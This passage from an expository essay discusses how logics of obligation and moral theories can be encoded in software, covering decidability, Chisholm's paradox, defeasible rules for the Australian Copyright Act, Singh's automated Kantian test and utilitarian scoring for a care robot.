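| First-order logic | Every child has a mother, even if nobody knows who she is | No. A prover can eventually confirm any conclusion that follows, but may run forever on one that doesn't | No general limit |
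| Higher-order logic | Whatever an agent's purpose is, the agent needs freedom to achieve it | No. In its standard interpretation, no set of proof rules even captures all the valid arguments | No general limit |

Datalog, a relative of Prolog, always finishes because its rules can refer to individuals but cannot construct new individuals. Among 1,000 people there are at most a million possible facts of the form "Z is a parent of X", so a program that keeps adding whatever follows must run out of facts to add. Prolog is not guaranteed to finish. Given the rule that X is a sibling of Y if Y is a sibling of X, it may try to show that Ann is Ben's sibling by showing that Ben is Ann's, and so on forever. Sergot and colleagues acknowledge that such loops sometimes prevent Prolog from reaching conclusions that follow from the rules.

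Benzmüller and colleagues chose higher-order logic for LogiKEy even though it is undecidable. Researchers still disagree about which deontic logic is best, and higher-order logic lets them define several and compare them with the same tools. It can also express theories that simpler languages would distort, such as Gewirth's argument about what every purposive agent needs. Undecidability was often not a problem in their case studies. Many questions fall within decidable parts of the logic, and the provers pass these to faster specialised programs. LogiKEy also uses a more permissive interpretation of the logic than the standard one. This interpretation has complete sets of proof rules, but whether a conclusion follows remains undecidable.

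By contrast, Abdelwahab (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Computational Islamic Jurisprudence (Fiqh)*, aims to use the least expressive language that can still state the rules, a principle he calls minimal sufficient expressiveness. He uses Datalog to derive rulings, and claims to prove that his system always terminates and that the questions put to it are decidable.

His clearest example is inheritance. He argues that the inheritance problems in al-Khwarizmi's ninth-century algebra book all reduce to linear equations. If a man leaves a wife, a son and a daughter, the wife receives an eighth under the usual rules and the son receives twice as much as the daughter. If the daughter's share is *x*, then 1/8 + 2*x* + *x* = 1, so *x* = 7/24. In the restricted theory of linear equations and inequalities over fractions, a mechanical procedure can prove or disprove every statement. Gödel showed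 that full arithmetic on whole numbers, by contrast, contains true statements that its axioms can't prove.

Inheritance suits this treatment unusually well, because the law already states the shares as fractions. Abdelwahab's strongest claims concern a single closed chapter of the law, and he lists extracting rules from the sources and testing at a larger scale among the remaining problems. Simple languages also make more work for the coder. Some provisions of the Nationality Act depend on whether a person would have become a citizen if he had not died, and Prolog has no direct way to express this. Sergot and colleagues had to write separate rules for people who had died, which they found extremely tedious.

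The two approaches seem to suit different jobs. A researcher comparing moral theories loses only a night if a prover runs until morning without an answer, but a benefits office in the same position can't give a claimant a decision. It would be sensible to design and test the norms in an expressive language and then apply them in a simple one, provided someone checks the translation.

### Splitting a thousand possessions

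Even a decidable question can take too long to answer. Joosten and Montoya García imagine a law for divorcing couples that assigns each of their possessions a value in euros and requires the split that makes the two shares as close in value as possible. Each item can go to either partner, so 1,000 items can be split in 2^1000 ways, a number with 302 digits. Fewer than 10^18 seconds have passed since the Big Bang, so no computer could try every split. Joosten and Montoya García conclude that nobody could check whether a program had divided the property fairly, and add that clever shortcuts mostly don't make such problems much easier.

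For this law, though, there is a shortcut that works. A great many of the splits give a partner exactly the same total, so a program can keep track of the totals instead of the splits. Take four items worth €3, €5, €8 and €9, or €25 altogether. One partner must get €12 or less, and the program lists the totals up to €12 that are possible as it considers each item:

| Items considered so far | Possible totals up to €12 |
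|---|---|
| €3 | 0, 3 |
| €3, €5 | 0, 3, 5, 8 |
| €3, €5, €8 | 0, 3, 5, 8, 11 |
| €3, €5, €8, €9 | 0, 3, 5, 8, 9, 11, 12 |

The best split is therefore €12 against €13, with the €3 and €9 items on one side. If the 1,000 items instead have whole-euro values adding up to €1 million, the table needs 1,000 rows and about 500,000 columns, so filling it takes about 5 × 10^8 simple steps. A laptop can do this in seconds. If the program also records which item first made each total possible, it can reconstruct the split. A judge who doubted the result could check it with a second program.

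The method is practical only when the values are reasonably small. Counting in cents multiplies the work by 100, which is still feasible. But if each item had an arbitrary 30-digit value, the table would need more than 10^30 columns. No known method is fast for all possible values, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. So Joosten and Montoya García are right that the general problem is hard, but the law they describe would be easy to apply to any real couple. Drafters should check the size of the actual numbers before giving up on a rule. They could also make the task easier by requiring only that the two sides come within, say, €100 of each other.

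### Moral theories that demand too much calculation

Many moral theories also require finding the best of an enormous number of combinations. A hospital that wants to do the most good with a fixed budget has to choose among sets of treatments, a problem closely related to the divorce problem. Planning ahead makes this harder. A robot with ten options at each of 20 steps has 10^20 possible plans, even before accounting for uncertainty or other people's reactions.

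Stenseke's *How to build nice robots* (2025) studies at length how limited computing resources constrain ethical decisions. It examines problems from consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, from duty-based theories and from virtue ethics, and finds that most of them are difficult to keep tractable. Under a duty-based theory, checking an act against 50 prohibitions takes only 50 checks, but if one of the prohibitions is on causing serious harm, the machine also has to predict the act's consequences.

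Intractability results typically mean that no known method quickly finds the exact best answer in every case. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, cites Stenseke's work as showing that moral problems are mathematically intractable. That is too strong if it means that machines can't handle these problems in practice, because the cases that arise may be easier, like the divorce, and a good answer may be enough.

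Robot designers already make this compromise. Dennis and Fisher describe a robot controller that simulates the results of possible actions and chooses the one that scores best, based partly on how close people come to danger. The first version divided the robot's surroundings into a grid and simulated every possible action. A later version, for a more complex robot, simulated only a sample, so it can miss the best action but can react in time. People also act without comparing every possible plan.

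### The halting problem and the undecided drone

Passamonti argues that learning machines cannot be moral agents because of the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this problem is undecidable.

To prove this, suppose that a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program stops on a given input. We could then write a program C that reads the code of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own code as input. If it does, C loops forever. If it doesn't, C stops. When C is given its own code, it stops only if H predicted that it would loop, and it loops only if H predicted that it would stop. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

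Joosten and Montoya García point out that, because of this theorem, there can be no infallible virus scanner and no program that verifies the correctness of every other program. A regulator therefore can't have a tool that always determines correctly whether any given code will break a given rule. But the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving things about a particular program, as the researchers did with Ethan. The regulator could require companies to supply such a proof, or to write their software in a language simple enough to check.

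Passamonti imagines a military drone on its way to destroy enemy aircraft. The drone has learned principles from data, including minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. When civilians suddenly gather near the target, it has to decide again. If its calculation never finishes, it will strike without having chosen to. Passamonti argues that a moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in all circumstances and in time. A separate "Moral Checking Machine" would have to guarantee this, and by Turing's theorem no such machine is possible. He limits the argument to machines that learn their principles from examples, because nobody can inspect what these machines have learned to establish whether they will always decide in time.

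The drone has a deadline, however, so the relevant question is whether its program will produce an answer within a fixed number of steps, say ten million. This is decidable, because one can run the program for that many steps and check. A designer can also add a timer that aborts the strike if the program has not produced a decision within two seconds, so that the drone always does something definite in time, whatever it has learned. In Passamonti's story, the civilians are in danger because the drone continues the attack by default, which is a design choice and not a consequence of Turing's result.

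The difficulty of inspecting learned principles also matters less than Passamonti suggests. A typical neural network performs a fixed number of operations to produce each output, so its designers know it will finish even if they have no idea what the output will be. They can't easily guarantee that the decision will be good, which is a serious worry about learning machines but a different problem from halting. A timer can't make the decision better, and aborting isn't always harmless. A drone defending a hospital from a missile may do more harm by giving up.

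Passamonti also claims, without argument, that a human operator in the same position would always reach a decision. But people sometimes freeze under pressure. If human decision-making is a kind of computation, no general method can predict whether it will finish, and by his standard people would not be moral agents either. If it is something else, he needs to show that separately, because Turing's theorem applies only to computation. Either way, an air force can't be certain that a pilot will never hesitate too long, and it doesn't conclude that pilots are incapable of moral choice.

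## What logics of obligation can and cannot express

Standard deontic logic is the best-studied logic of obligation. Benzmüller and colleagues derived a contradiction in it from ordinary data protection rules. The logic works well as long as everybody complies, but problems arise when somebody has already broken a rule or when two duties conflict. Logicians have repaired most of the faults, though each repair removes something that a coder might want.

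### Obligation as truth in ideal worlds

Standard deontic logic adds the operator O to propositional logic, with Pp (permission) as shorthand for ¬O¬p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it two axioms and one rule of its own:

- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a shop must see to it that it gives a receipt whenever it takes payment, and it must take payment, then it must give a receipt.
- Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
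- If p is a theorem, meaning that logic alone can prove it, then Op is a theorem too. It is therefore obligatory that it either rains or doesn't rain.

The rule that every theorem is obligatory looks odd, but nobody can breach such a duty, because a theorem cannot be false. Few logicians defend the rule as more than a convenience.

The semantics uses possible worlds. Each world has a set of acceptable worlds, in which nobody breaches the obligations that hold in the original world. Op is true if p is true in every acceptable world, and Pp is true if p is true in at least one. There must always be at least one acceptable world, which is why the second axiom holds. If p is true in all the acceptable worlds, then ¬p is false in at least one of them, so ¬p can't be obligatory as well.

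This fixes the formalisation of the speed limit. If a coder writes the rule as (P ∧ Q) → OR, a program derives only that the car ought to be doing 35 or less, because Op doesn't imply p.

But the two axioms and the rule also imply that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is itself obligatory. If q follows from p, then p → q is a theorem, so O(p → q) is one too, and the first axiom gives Op → Oq. In 1941 Alf Ross pointed out an awkward result of this kind, that if you ought to post a letter, you ought to post it or burn it. This result can be soundly defended, because anyone who burns the letter still breaches the original duty. But a program that checks duties one by one would report the derived duty as fulfilled when the letter is burned.

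Another example, which McNamara takes from the logician Lennart Åqvist, is harder to dismiss. When thieves are robbing a bank, the guard ought to know about it. Nobody can know something false, so if the guard knows that there is a robbery, there is one. It follows that there ought to be a robbery. The guard's duty makes sense only because something has already gone wrong, but nothing has gone wrong in the acceptable worlds.

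### The man who stays at home

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the most important puzzle of this kind in 1963. It consists of four sentences about a man called Jones:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

There is nothing contradictory about this situation, and none of the sentences seems to follow from the others. A good encoding should preserve both features. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming", the most natural one is Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t and ¬g. It leads to a contradiction in a few steps:

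- By the first axiom, O(g → t) gives Og → Ot. Since Og is a premise, Ot follows.
- From ¬g → O¬t and ¬g, modus ponens gives O¬t.
- By the second axiom, Ot implies ¬O¬t, which contradicts O¬t.

One of the two conditional duties here has O outside the brackets, and the other has it inside the conditional. None of the other combinations works.

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Logical fault | What a program would derive about telling the neighbours |
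|---|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | Contradiction | Everything |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | 3 follows from 1 | He ought to tell them he is coming |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | 2 follows from 4 | He ought not to tell them |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | 3 follows from 1, and 2 from 4 | Nothing |

The faults in the lower rows arise because "if … then" in propositional logic is true whenever its first part is false. Jones goes in every acceptable world, so "if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them" is true in all of them, and so is "if he doesn't go, he burns their house down". Likewise, the fact that he doesn't go is enough to make both g → Ot and g → O¬t true. A formula that is true for this reason gives no information about what Jones should do in the case it describes.

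In the second row, the program would have Jones announce a visit he isn't going to make. The third row gives the right result for the message. But standard deontic logic also lets us combine two duties, so Og and O¬t yield O(g ∧ ¬t), a duty to turn up unannounced. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes a stranger version. If you ought to keep a promise, and ought to apologise if you don't, then once you have broken it you ought both to keep it and to apologise for not keeping it. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity.

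Almost everyone in the field now agrees that the ordinary O and the ordinary "if" can't represent duties like the one in sentence 3, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations. A machine that applies norms can hardly do without them, because fines, compensation, apologies and repairs all depend on someone having failed to do what they should. The data protection example has the same structure as Chisholm's, with lawful processing in place of going to help and keeping the data in place of telling the neighbours. Even a machine that never broke a rule itself would need a way to determine what to do when it found that a person had broken one.

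### Conflicting promises

Suppose you promise one friend that you will meet Jones this evening and promise another that you won't. You seem to have both a duty to meet him (Oj) and a duty not to (O¬j). People get into this position, but standard deontic logic treats it as a contradiction, from which anything follows.

Even without the second axiom, which rules out conflicts, a single conflict makes everything obligatory. The formula p → (¬p → q) is a theorem of propositional logic, so O(p → (¬p → q)) is also a theorem. Applying the first axiom twice gives Op → (O¬p → Oq), where q can be anything. Your two promises therefore oblige you to sell your house and also oblige you not to. In terms of worlds, no world is acceptable, so every statement is trivially true in all acceptable worlds. McNamara adds that a conflict between two duties can no longer be distinguished in this logic from a single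 duty to do something logically impossible. Making incompatible promises to two friends becomes equivalent to promising one of them to square the circle.

Hansson separates the real moral problem of knowing what to do when duties conflict from the inference that such a conflict makes everything obligatory. He treats the inference as a product of the logic, because nobody reasons that way about actual promises, and recommends studying the moral problem with a logic that does not allow it.

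van der Torre and Tan show that the two can be separated with some care. One route to the absurd result weakens Op to O(p ∨ q) and then combines this with O¬p to get Oq. Logicians can't simply ban such combinations, because some are useful. If a doctor must be in the hospital or on call, and must not be on call, then she must be in the hospital. Van der Torre and Tan therefore divide the reasoning into two phases. Duties can be combined with each other only in the first phase and weakened only in the second. The inference about the doctor goes through, since it starts by combining two given duties, but the absurd one needs a weakened duty too early.

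In many conflicts, though, one duty plainly matters more. If you have agreed to meet someone for lunch and your child starts choking, you should rush the child to hospital. Blocking the absurd inference prevents the program from concluding that you must sell your house, but the language also needs some way to state priorities before the program can choose between lunch and the hospital.

### Tea or coffee

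"You may have tea or coffee" normally means that the guest can choose. The obvious encoding, P(t ∨ c), is weaker. It is true if the guest has either drink in at least one acceptable world, so it can be true even when coffee is forbidden.

A coder might want to add the principle P(p ∨ q) → (Pp ∧ Pq), under which permission for p or q implies permission for each. In standard deontic logic, this would make everything permitted if anything is. The logic already allows P(p ∨ q) to be inferred from Pp, so if a guest may have tea, the guest may have tea or steal the silver. With the new principle, it follows that the guest may steal the silver.

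Hansson shows that the principle fails even without that weakening step, as long as we can swap logically equivalent sentences. Since p is equivalent to (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q), the principle makes Pp imply P(p ∧ q). For example, permission to go for a walk this evening would imply permission to go for a walk and shoot a policeman.

Hansson explains that free choice depends on how someone has divided up the options. "I walk with an umbrella or I walk without one" is logically equivalent to "I walk and shoot a policeman or I walk and don't", since both amount to "I walk". Yet society lets me choose freely only between the first two options. Hansson suggests treating free choice as a property of the set of options rather than of the sentence that joins them with "or".

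A coder can often avoid the problem by writing Pt and Pc separately. But then a person has to draw the inference before the program starts, and do so correctly each time. "Staff may take Christmas Eve or New Year's Eve off, as their manager decides" has the same "may" and "or", but doesn't let staff choose. Writing Pt and Pc also leaves open whether the guest may have both.

### Ranking the worlds that are not ideal

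The most direct answer to Chisholm's paradox is to consider non-ideal worlds as well as ideal ones. Benzmüller and colleagues describe Åqvist's logic E, whose basic formula is a conditional obligation O(q/p), "q ought to be the case, given p". The semantics ranks worlds from better to worse. O(q/p) is true if q is true in all the best worlds where p is true, and plain Oq means that q is true in the best worlds overall.

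Suppose that the best worlds are those in which Jones goes and tells his neighbours he is coming. Below them are the worlds in which he stays at home and doesn't tell them he is coming, and lower still are those in which he stays at home but tells them he is. Worlds in which he goes unannounced can rank anywhere below the best. Jones goes in the best worlds overall, so Og is true. In the best worlds where he goes, he tells them, so O(t/g) is true. In the best worlds where he stays at home, he doesn't tell them, so O(¬t/¬g) is true. These three sentences are consistent with his staying at home, and none of the four follows from the others.

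The repair gives up a form of modus ponens. O¬t no longer follows from O(¬t/¬g) and the fact that Jones doesn't go. Ot is still true, because he tells them in the best worlds overall. To give useful advice, a program has to work out what Jones ought to do given that he isn't going, so someone must decide when his not going counts as settled. If he is merely reluctant, the advice should still be to go.

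A ranking handles exceptions well. You can have a duty to turn up for lunch without having that duty given that your child is choking, because you may miss lunch in all the best worlds where your child is choking. But the logic doesn't separate relevant conditions from irrelevant ones, so a program can't infer that you must turn up given that it is Tuesday unless someone supplies more information about Tuesdays. The logic also has a counterpart of the first axiom for each condition, so two conflicting duties under the same condition still make everything obligatory under that condition.

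*Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* goes further and bases permission directly on a preference relation, instead of treating something as obligatory when it is true throughout a set of chosen worlds. Anything better than something permitted is itself permitted. This avoids the paradoxes of standard deontic logic, but the paper leaves open which kind of preference relation would be best. That makes the approach awkward for anyone encoding a law, since statutes list duties but almost never specify which of two possible breaches would be worse.

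### Norms without truth values

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, represents norms as a set of pairs (a, b), read as "if a, then b", instead of using ideal worlds. It takes facts as input and gives obligations as output. The norms are neither true nor false, so the logic doesn't need Hansson's device of replacing "Jane ought to help her brother" with a true or false sentence about a moral code.

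For Chisholm's story, a coder would write one rule requiring Jones to go whatever happens, and add (g, t) and (¬g, ¬t). Given the input ¬g, the output in the simplest version is that Jones ought to go and ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. The rule (g, t) has no effect because he isn't going. The two duties don't contradict each other, and each can be traced to the rule that produced it, which is useful to anyone who wants to appeal.

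The output still contains the pragmatic oddity, since the two duties together require Jones to turn up unannounced. Other versions of the logic feed the output back in as input. The duty to go then triggers the rule about telling, and the program ends up with t and ¬t, as in standard deontic logic. Logicians can add constraints that discard clashing outputs. But a coder has to choose among these versions, and the text of the norm gives little guidance.

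Input/output logic is also harder to implement in software. Theorem provers work best with logics that define truth in terms of possible worlds, but input/output logic defines its results by a procedure. Benzmüller and colleagues call this the main difficulty in adding it to LogiKEY. When they wrote in 2019, there had been only first experiments with two versions of the logic.

### Exceptions and reparations

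Defeasible deontic logic looks more like a statute. It combines operators for obligation and permission with defeasible rules, and lets the coder state that one rule is stronger than another. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) describes how legally trained coders used it to encode parts of the Australian Copyright Act.

A rule applies when all its conditions have been established. To prove a conclusion, the program needs an applicable rule that supports it. It must also show that each rule for the opposite conclusion either doesn't apply or is defeated by a stronger one.

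Section 31(1)(c) of the Act shows how this works. It gives the owner of copyright in a literary, musical or dramatic work the exclusive right to rent out sound recordings of it commercially, but makes an exception for computer programs, which otherwise count as literary works. One coder's version, slightly simplified, was:

- Rule r: if the work is of one of these kinds and is under copyright, the owner has the exclusive rental right.
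- Rule s: if the work is a computer program, the owner does not have this right.
- Priority: s is stronger than r.

Suppose a publisher asks about an audiobook of a novel. Rule r applies. Rule s supports the opposite conclusion, but it doesn't apply because nobody has established that the novel is a computer program, so the publisher has the right. If the work is accounting software, both rules apply, but s is stronger, so the program concludes that the owner doesn't have the right.

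If the coder had forgotten to state the priority, the program would reach no conclusion about the accounting software. This is much better than deriving everything, because the error affects only that question. But the Act gives a clear answer, and a user might mistake the program's lack of one for permission.

The logic can also use a reparation chain to express duties that arise after a breach. For a library, the chain might be "return the book by the due date ⊙ pay a fine", where ⊙ means roughly "or failing that". At first, only returning the book is obligatory. If the borrower misses the due date, paying the fine becomes obligatory and compensates for the breach. A third link could suspend the borrower's card if the fine remains unpaid.

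Chisholm's sentences cause no contradiction either. The program derives that Jones ought to go and that he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. Each conclusion concerns a single atom or its negation, so the program doesn't combine the two duties into a duty to go without telling them.

That simplicity limits what a coder can express. In Turnip, the programming language that Witt and colleagues used, a coder can put "or" in the conditions of a rule but not in its conclusion. "The seller must repair or replace the goods" therefore has no direct translation. A reparation chain would be wrong, because it would allow replacement only after the seller had breached a duty to repair. The coder can invent an atom such as "the seller has put things right" and add rules that make it true if the seller repairs or replaces the goods. This works, but the program cannot make the kind of inference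 used in the example of the doctor and the hospital unless the coder writes it in.

Somebody also has to set the priorities. Lawyers have conventions for this, such as preferring a specific rule to a general one, but morality has no agreed conventions. A program would rank the child above the lunch only because its coder did.

### Distinctions that have no symbol

All these repairs concern which conclusions follow from which premises. Hansson also warns about the consequences when a formal language lacks a distinction that people need, and about habits that stop its users from noticing the lack.

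A logic can mislead by using a single symbol for different concepts. Most deontic logics have one operator, O, for both "must" and "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the sentence "Although you can skip the meeting, you ought to attend", which most people would find sensible. If a stands for attending, the sentence becomes P¬a ∧ Oa. But P¬a is equivalent to ¬Oa, so this is a contradiction. In a workplace safety code, "must" may mark a legal requirement and "should" only a recommendation, so a coder who writes O for both turns recommendations into legal requirements. Hansson makes the same complaint about conditional obligation, where one formula has to cover both general rules and statements about what someone's duties would be in circumstances that never arise.

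Formal models also oversimplify, because adding a new factor to a system that already works is awkward. Hansson gives the example of logics of value, which tend to leave out everyday judgements such as "acceptable" and "fairly good". Deontic logic has a similar gap. The standard system classes everything as obligatory, forbidden or optional, so volunteering for a dangerous rescue has the same status as choosing a blue tie.

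Hansson notes that predicate logic assumes a world of particular objects, which makes it a poor fit for Plato's metaphysics. For norms, a more troublesome assumption is that duties attach to states of affairs, without specifying who must bring them about. If Jane is a stranger to your family, she must not discipline your child or prevent you from doing so, because neither is her business. If p is "the child is disciplined", these duties become O¬p and O¬¬p, which contradict each other. Logicians solve this by adding an operator for "Jane brings it about that", so they can write that she ought not to bring about p and ought not to bring about ¬p. A coder who uses only O has no place to record whose duty it is.

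Mathematical convenience can also make a concept look more basic than it is. Logicians of preference usually start with "at least as good as" and define "better" and "equal in value" from it, although Hansson thinks the reverse would be more natural. Others claim that "better" is the fundamental value concept because "good" can be defined from it but not the other way round. Hansson replies that such a definition doesn't show which concept is fundamental. He cites a survey of 123 languages that found none in which the plain adjective, such as "tall", derives from the comparative.

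Constructions chosen for convenience can lack any ordinary meaning. In some systems, a state of affairs is good if it is better than a tautology, but it is unclear what it would mean to compare a holiday with "it is raining or it is not raining". A related danger is that researchers spend their time on puzzles that exist only inside the formal system, such as the inference from two conflicting promises to a duty to sell your house.

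Hansson's last complaint, about style, is that many logicians introduce formal constructions without explaining them and leave readers to interpret them, so they make important philosophical decisions without defending or even stating them. He compares the result to the writing of the most obscure postmodernists. Unexplained formulas are a more serious problem in software than in philosophy, because users of a benefits program never see them and can't ask what the coder meant by the obligation operator O.

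Some items on the list matter more than others to people who encode laws. Starting from "at least as good as" is unlikely to cause anyone to lose their benefits. His complaint that logical models seldom represent time explicitly applies less to newer languages such as Turnip, which has dates and durations built in. Treating "should" as "must" seems the most dangerous mistake on the list, because the program still runs normally and nothing alerts the coder.

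### A paradox as a specification

Defenders of deontic logic can reply that known paradoxes help logicians design better logics, because once someone has shown exactly which inference goes wrong, others can build a system without it and test it. José Carmo and Andrew Jones did this in 2002. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they required, among other things, that an encoding of Chisholm's sentences be consistent, keep the sentences independent, give both conditional duties the same form, record that a breach has occurred and avoid the pragmatic oddity. Their logic meets all their requirements. Benzmüller and colleagues likewise tested their implementation of E on standard examples of duties after a breach.

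The paradoxes have led to new logics. In *Two dimensional standard deontic logic*, de Boer and Gabbay present a variant of the standard system that they say can overcome the paradoxes of Chisholm, Ross and others. They remark that the necessary ideas were available in the 1970s. Several logics can formalise duties that arise after a breach, so Chisholm's paradox doesn't show that this is impossible.

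But a solution that meets the specification may still be wrong. Carmo and Jones avoid the contradiction by distinguishing ideal obligations from actual ones, which depend on what is still possible given what people have decided to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have these two meanings, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. They can't both guide it, because they can conflict. If only actual obligations do, the uncomfortable result is that someone can escape a promise by firmly deciding to break it. Keeping the promise is then no longer possible in the relevant sense, so there is no actual obligation to keep it.

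The reply also works only for known paradoxes. Chisholm's puzzle is easy to recognise because it has four short sentences that are plainly consistent. With several hundred rules, few people have a firm view of what should follow, so a wrong inference may look like a surprising but correct result. A coder can reduce this risk by rewriting the known paradoxes in the vocabulary of the statute and running them before encoding the rest. For a library's rules, the coder would check what the program derives when a borrower has lost a book, has two incompatible duties, or may renew a loan online or at the desk.

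## How the available tools favour some moral theories and measures

A coder who has chosen a logic still has to decide which moral theory to write in it. Some theories are easier than others to express in formulas or numbers, and some researchers say this influenced their choice.

### What researchers have encoded

*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to build moral reasoning into machines. Besides consequentialism, it distinguishes two main families of theory: deontology, which judges an act by rules or duties, and virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. It describes consequentialism as a popular choice, perhaps the most popular, because it is easy to modify. A coder can give each outcome a number and change it later.

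Their own examples are more mixed. They list 20 works that use explicit rules (including traffic laws and the laws of war), 8 that use consequences and 7 that use virtues. Some works appear in more than one group. The list isn't meant to be exhaustive, so it is weak evidence about which theory is most popular.

The seven works on virtue show another effect of formal convenience, which is that a theory can appear on the list after losing much of what made it distinctive. Zhong and colleagues say that virtue ethics is more abstract and harder to implement, and that researchers interpret it in different ways. One project gives an automated vehicle a "character" that determines how strongly each rule applies to it, so an ambulance with a dying patient may run a red light. Another treats virtues as preferences between values. Aristotle thought that a courageous person also feels the right amount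 of fear, which is hard to express as the strength of a rule or a preference.

### Kant's test as an axiom

Immanuel Kant's ethics is an obvious candidate for encoding because its central principle is already a test. His Formula of Universal Law tells people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) used about 100 lines of code to add this formula as an axiom to an existing Isabelle implementation of Carmo and Jones's logic of obligation.

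Her system judges maxims, the principles on which people understand themselves to be acting. A maxim has three parts, (C, A, G), read as "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". One example is "When short of money, falsely promise to repay a loan in order to get some easy cash." The test uses these definitions:

- An agent wills a maxim if, in every possible world where C holds, the agent does A.
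- The maxim is effective for the agent if G comes about exactly when the agent wills the maxim.
- The maxim is not universalisable if it stops being effective whenever everyone wills it.
- A maxim that is not universalisable is prohibited, provided that C does not already contain A or G.

If everyone who was short of money made false promises, lenders would stop lending and nobody would get cash this way, so the maxim is prohibited.

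Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's interpretation of Kant, on which a maxim fails if it would defeat its own goal when everyone acted on it. This rules out a mother killing her crying children to get some sleep, because if all mothers acted this way, she might not have survived her own infancy. On a rival interpretation, a maxim fails only if the act becomes impossible when everyone does it. That interpretation cannot rule out the mother's act, because killing remains possible however many people do it.

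The last definition contains a proviso that Singh had not found in the philosophical literature. Without it, her axiom was inconsistent because of maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast." She argues that such maxims cannot guide anyone's action, so the test should not apply to them.

The system also needs some facts. To judge lying, Singh assumes that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody will believe it. A lie achieves its goal only if somebody believes it, so Isabelle can prove that lying is prohibited. A joke doesn't need anyone to believe it, so Isabelle proves that joking is permissible.

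A harder case is the murderer who comes to your door and asks where his victim is. Korsgaard argues that he must be concealing his purpose, so you would be lying to a liar, which she thinks Kant's test allows. Singh encodes several assumptions about what the murderer would believe, and Isabelle proves that the lie is permissible. But Singh notes in a code comment that the proof doesn't use the commonsense assumptions, because they are too weak to produce a prohibition. The proof therefore confirms Korsgaard's verdict without testing her reasons.

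Singh also wrote eight tests of whether an encoding is faithful to Kant, one of which is that obligations never contradict each other. Her system passes all eight, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passes two, and the logic without any Kantian axiom passes none. She checked her work against these tests while developing it, so the perfect score is less impressive than one on tests someone else had written afterwards.

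### Less data, but a harder description

Singh claims that Kant's moral theory is the most natural to automate, not that it is the best. A consequentialist program needs data about the world before and after an act, and the amount grows with the number of people affected. But a computer can represent a maxim the same way whether it affects one person or a million. Virtue ethics would require a representation of someone's whole character, and the coder would first have to choose a list of virtues, which would be controversial. Singh accepts that a system ready for practical use might need a different theory.

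Some of this saving disappears when someone has to write down the maxim. Suppose a man called John Doe adopts the maxim of lying for easy money whenever his name is John Doe. His maxim passes the test, since too few people share the name to destroy trust. The obvious reply is that the name is morally irrelevant, but Singh's system cannot identify which circumstances are relevant. In another of her examples, a man plans to marry the man he wants to share his life with. Critics say his maxim fails if the only circumstance it gives is "When I am a man", because universal adoption would end sexual reproduction. Kantians reply that the proper maxim begins "When I love a man", which passes.

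Choosing between those descriptions requires knowing why people marry. Singh acknowledges the problem and suggests that future systems might use machine learning to formulate maxims. Kant's theory may need less information about consequences, but it needs more judgement in describing the act, and Isabelle can't check that judgement.

### Principles with facts attached

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose a similar test that takes its facts from observation. They apply it to action plans, which state an agent's reasons for an action. A thief's plan might be "If I want an item on display in a shop and can get away with stealing it, I will steal it." Under their generalisation principle, the thief must be able to believe rationally that everyone with these reasons could act on them while the reasons still applied. The plan fails because if everyone did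 so, shops would improve their security and the thief could no longer get away with stealing.

Kim and colleagues call the claim to be checked a test proposition. Ethics determines which proposition to test, and researchers then use evidence to find out whether it is true. For the thief, they could ask shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft. For an ambulance that uses its siren on every trip, they could look for evidence on whether drivers would start ignoring sirens. This test checks whether the agent's reasons would still hold, whereas Singh's checks whether the agent's goal would fail.

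A plan must pass two further tests. The first, respect for autonomy, forbids plans that conflict with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent. The second requires the plan to produce at least as much total benefit as any available alternative that passes both the autonomy test and the earlier test. Consequences therefore matter only in choosing among acts that the other principles allow.

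Kim and colleagues note that the if-then form of an action plan is convenient for coding. But they borrow the notation of modal logic without defining a deductive system or a formal semantics, so a programmer would have to supply more before a machine could use their formulas. Their notation also has a symbol for possibility but none for likelihood, which matters in one of their examples about driving.

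A pedestrian runs in front of a car while another driver follows close behind. Braking passes the autonomy test because the second driver could avoid a crash. Not braking fails the test because the pedestrian would certainly be hurt. Kim and colleagues conclude that the first driver should brake, and that total benefits need not be compared because only one option remains. The result would be the same if the second driver had only a 1% chance of escaping injury.

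### Adding benefits and subtracting wrongs

Numbers handle likelihood more easily. A simple utilitarian program gives each act a score by adding up its effects on everyone:

U(a) = u₁(a) + u₂(a) + … + uₙ(a)

where uᵢ(a) is the benefit or harm of act a to person i. If the effects are uncertain, the program multiplies each possible effect by its probability before adding. It then picks the act with the highest score. Zhong and colleagues found that many systems simply add the values in this way. Some researchers leave open where the values come from, while others use health or the number of deaths.

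A coder can include duties by subtracting something for each breach. Suppose a home-care robot could tell a woman about an illness that her father mentioned in confidence. The coder rates the benefit of telling her at 3 and the seriousness of breaking the confidence at 2, and gives confidences a weight w. The score for telling her is

3 − 2w

If the robot speaks only when the score is positive, it tells her only when the weight w is below 1.5. It would tell her at a weight of 1, where the score is 1, but not at a weight of 2, where the score is −1.

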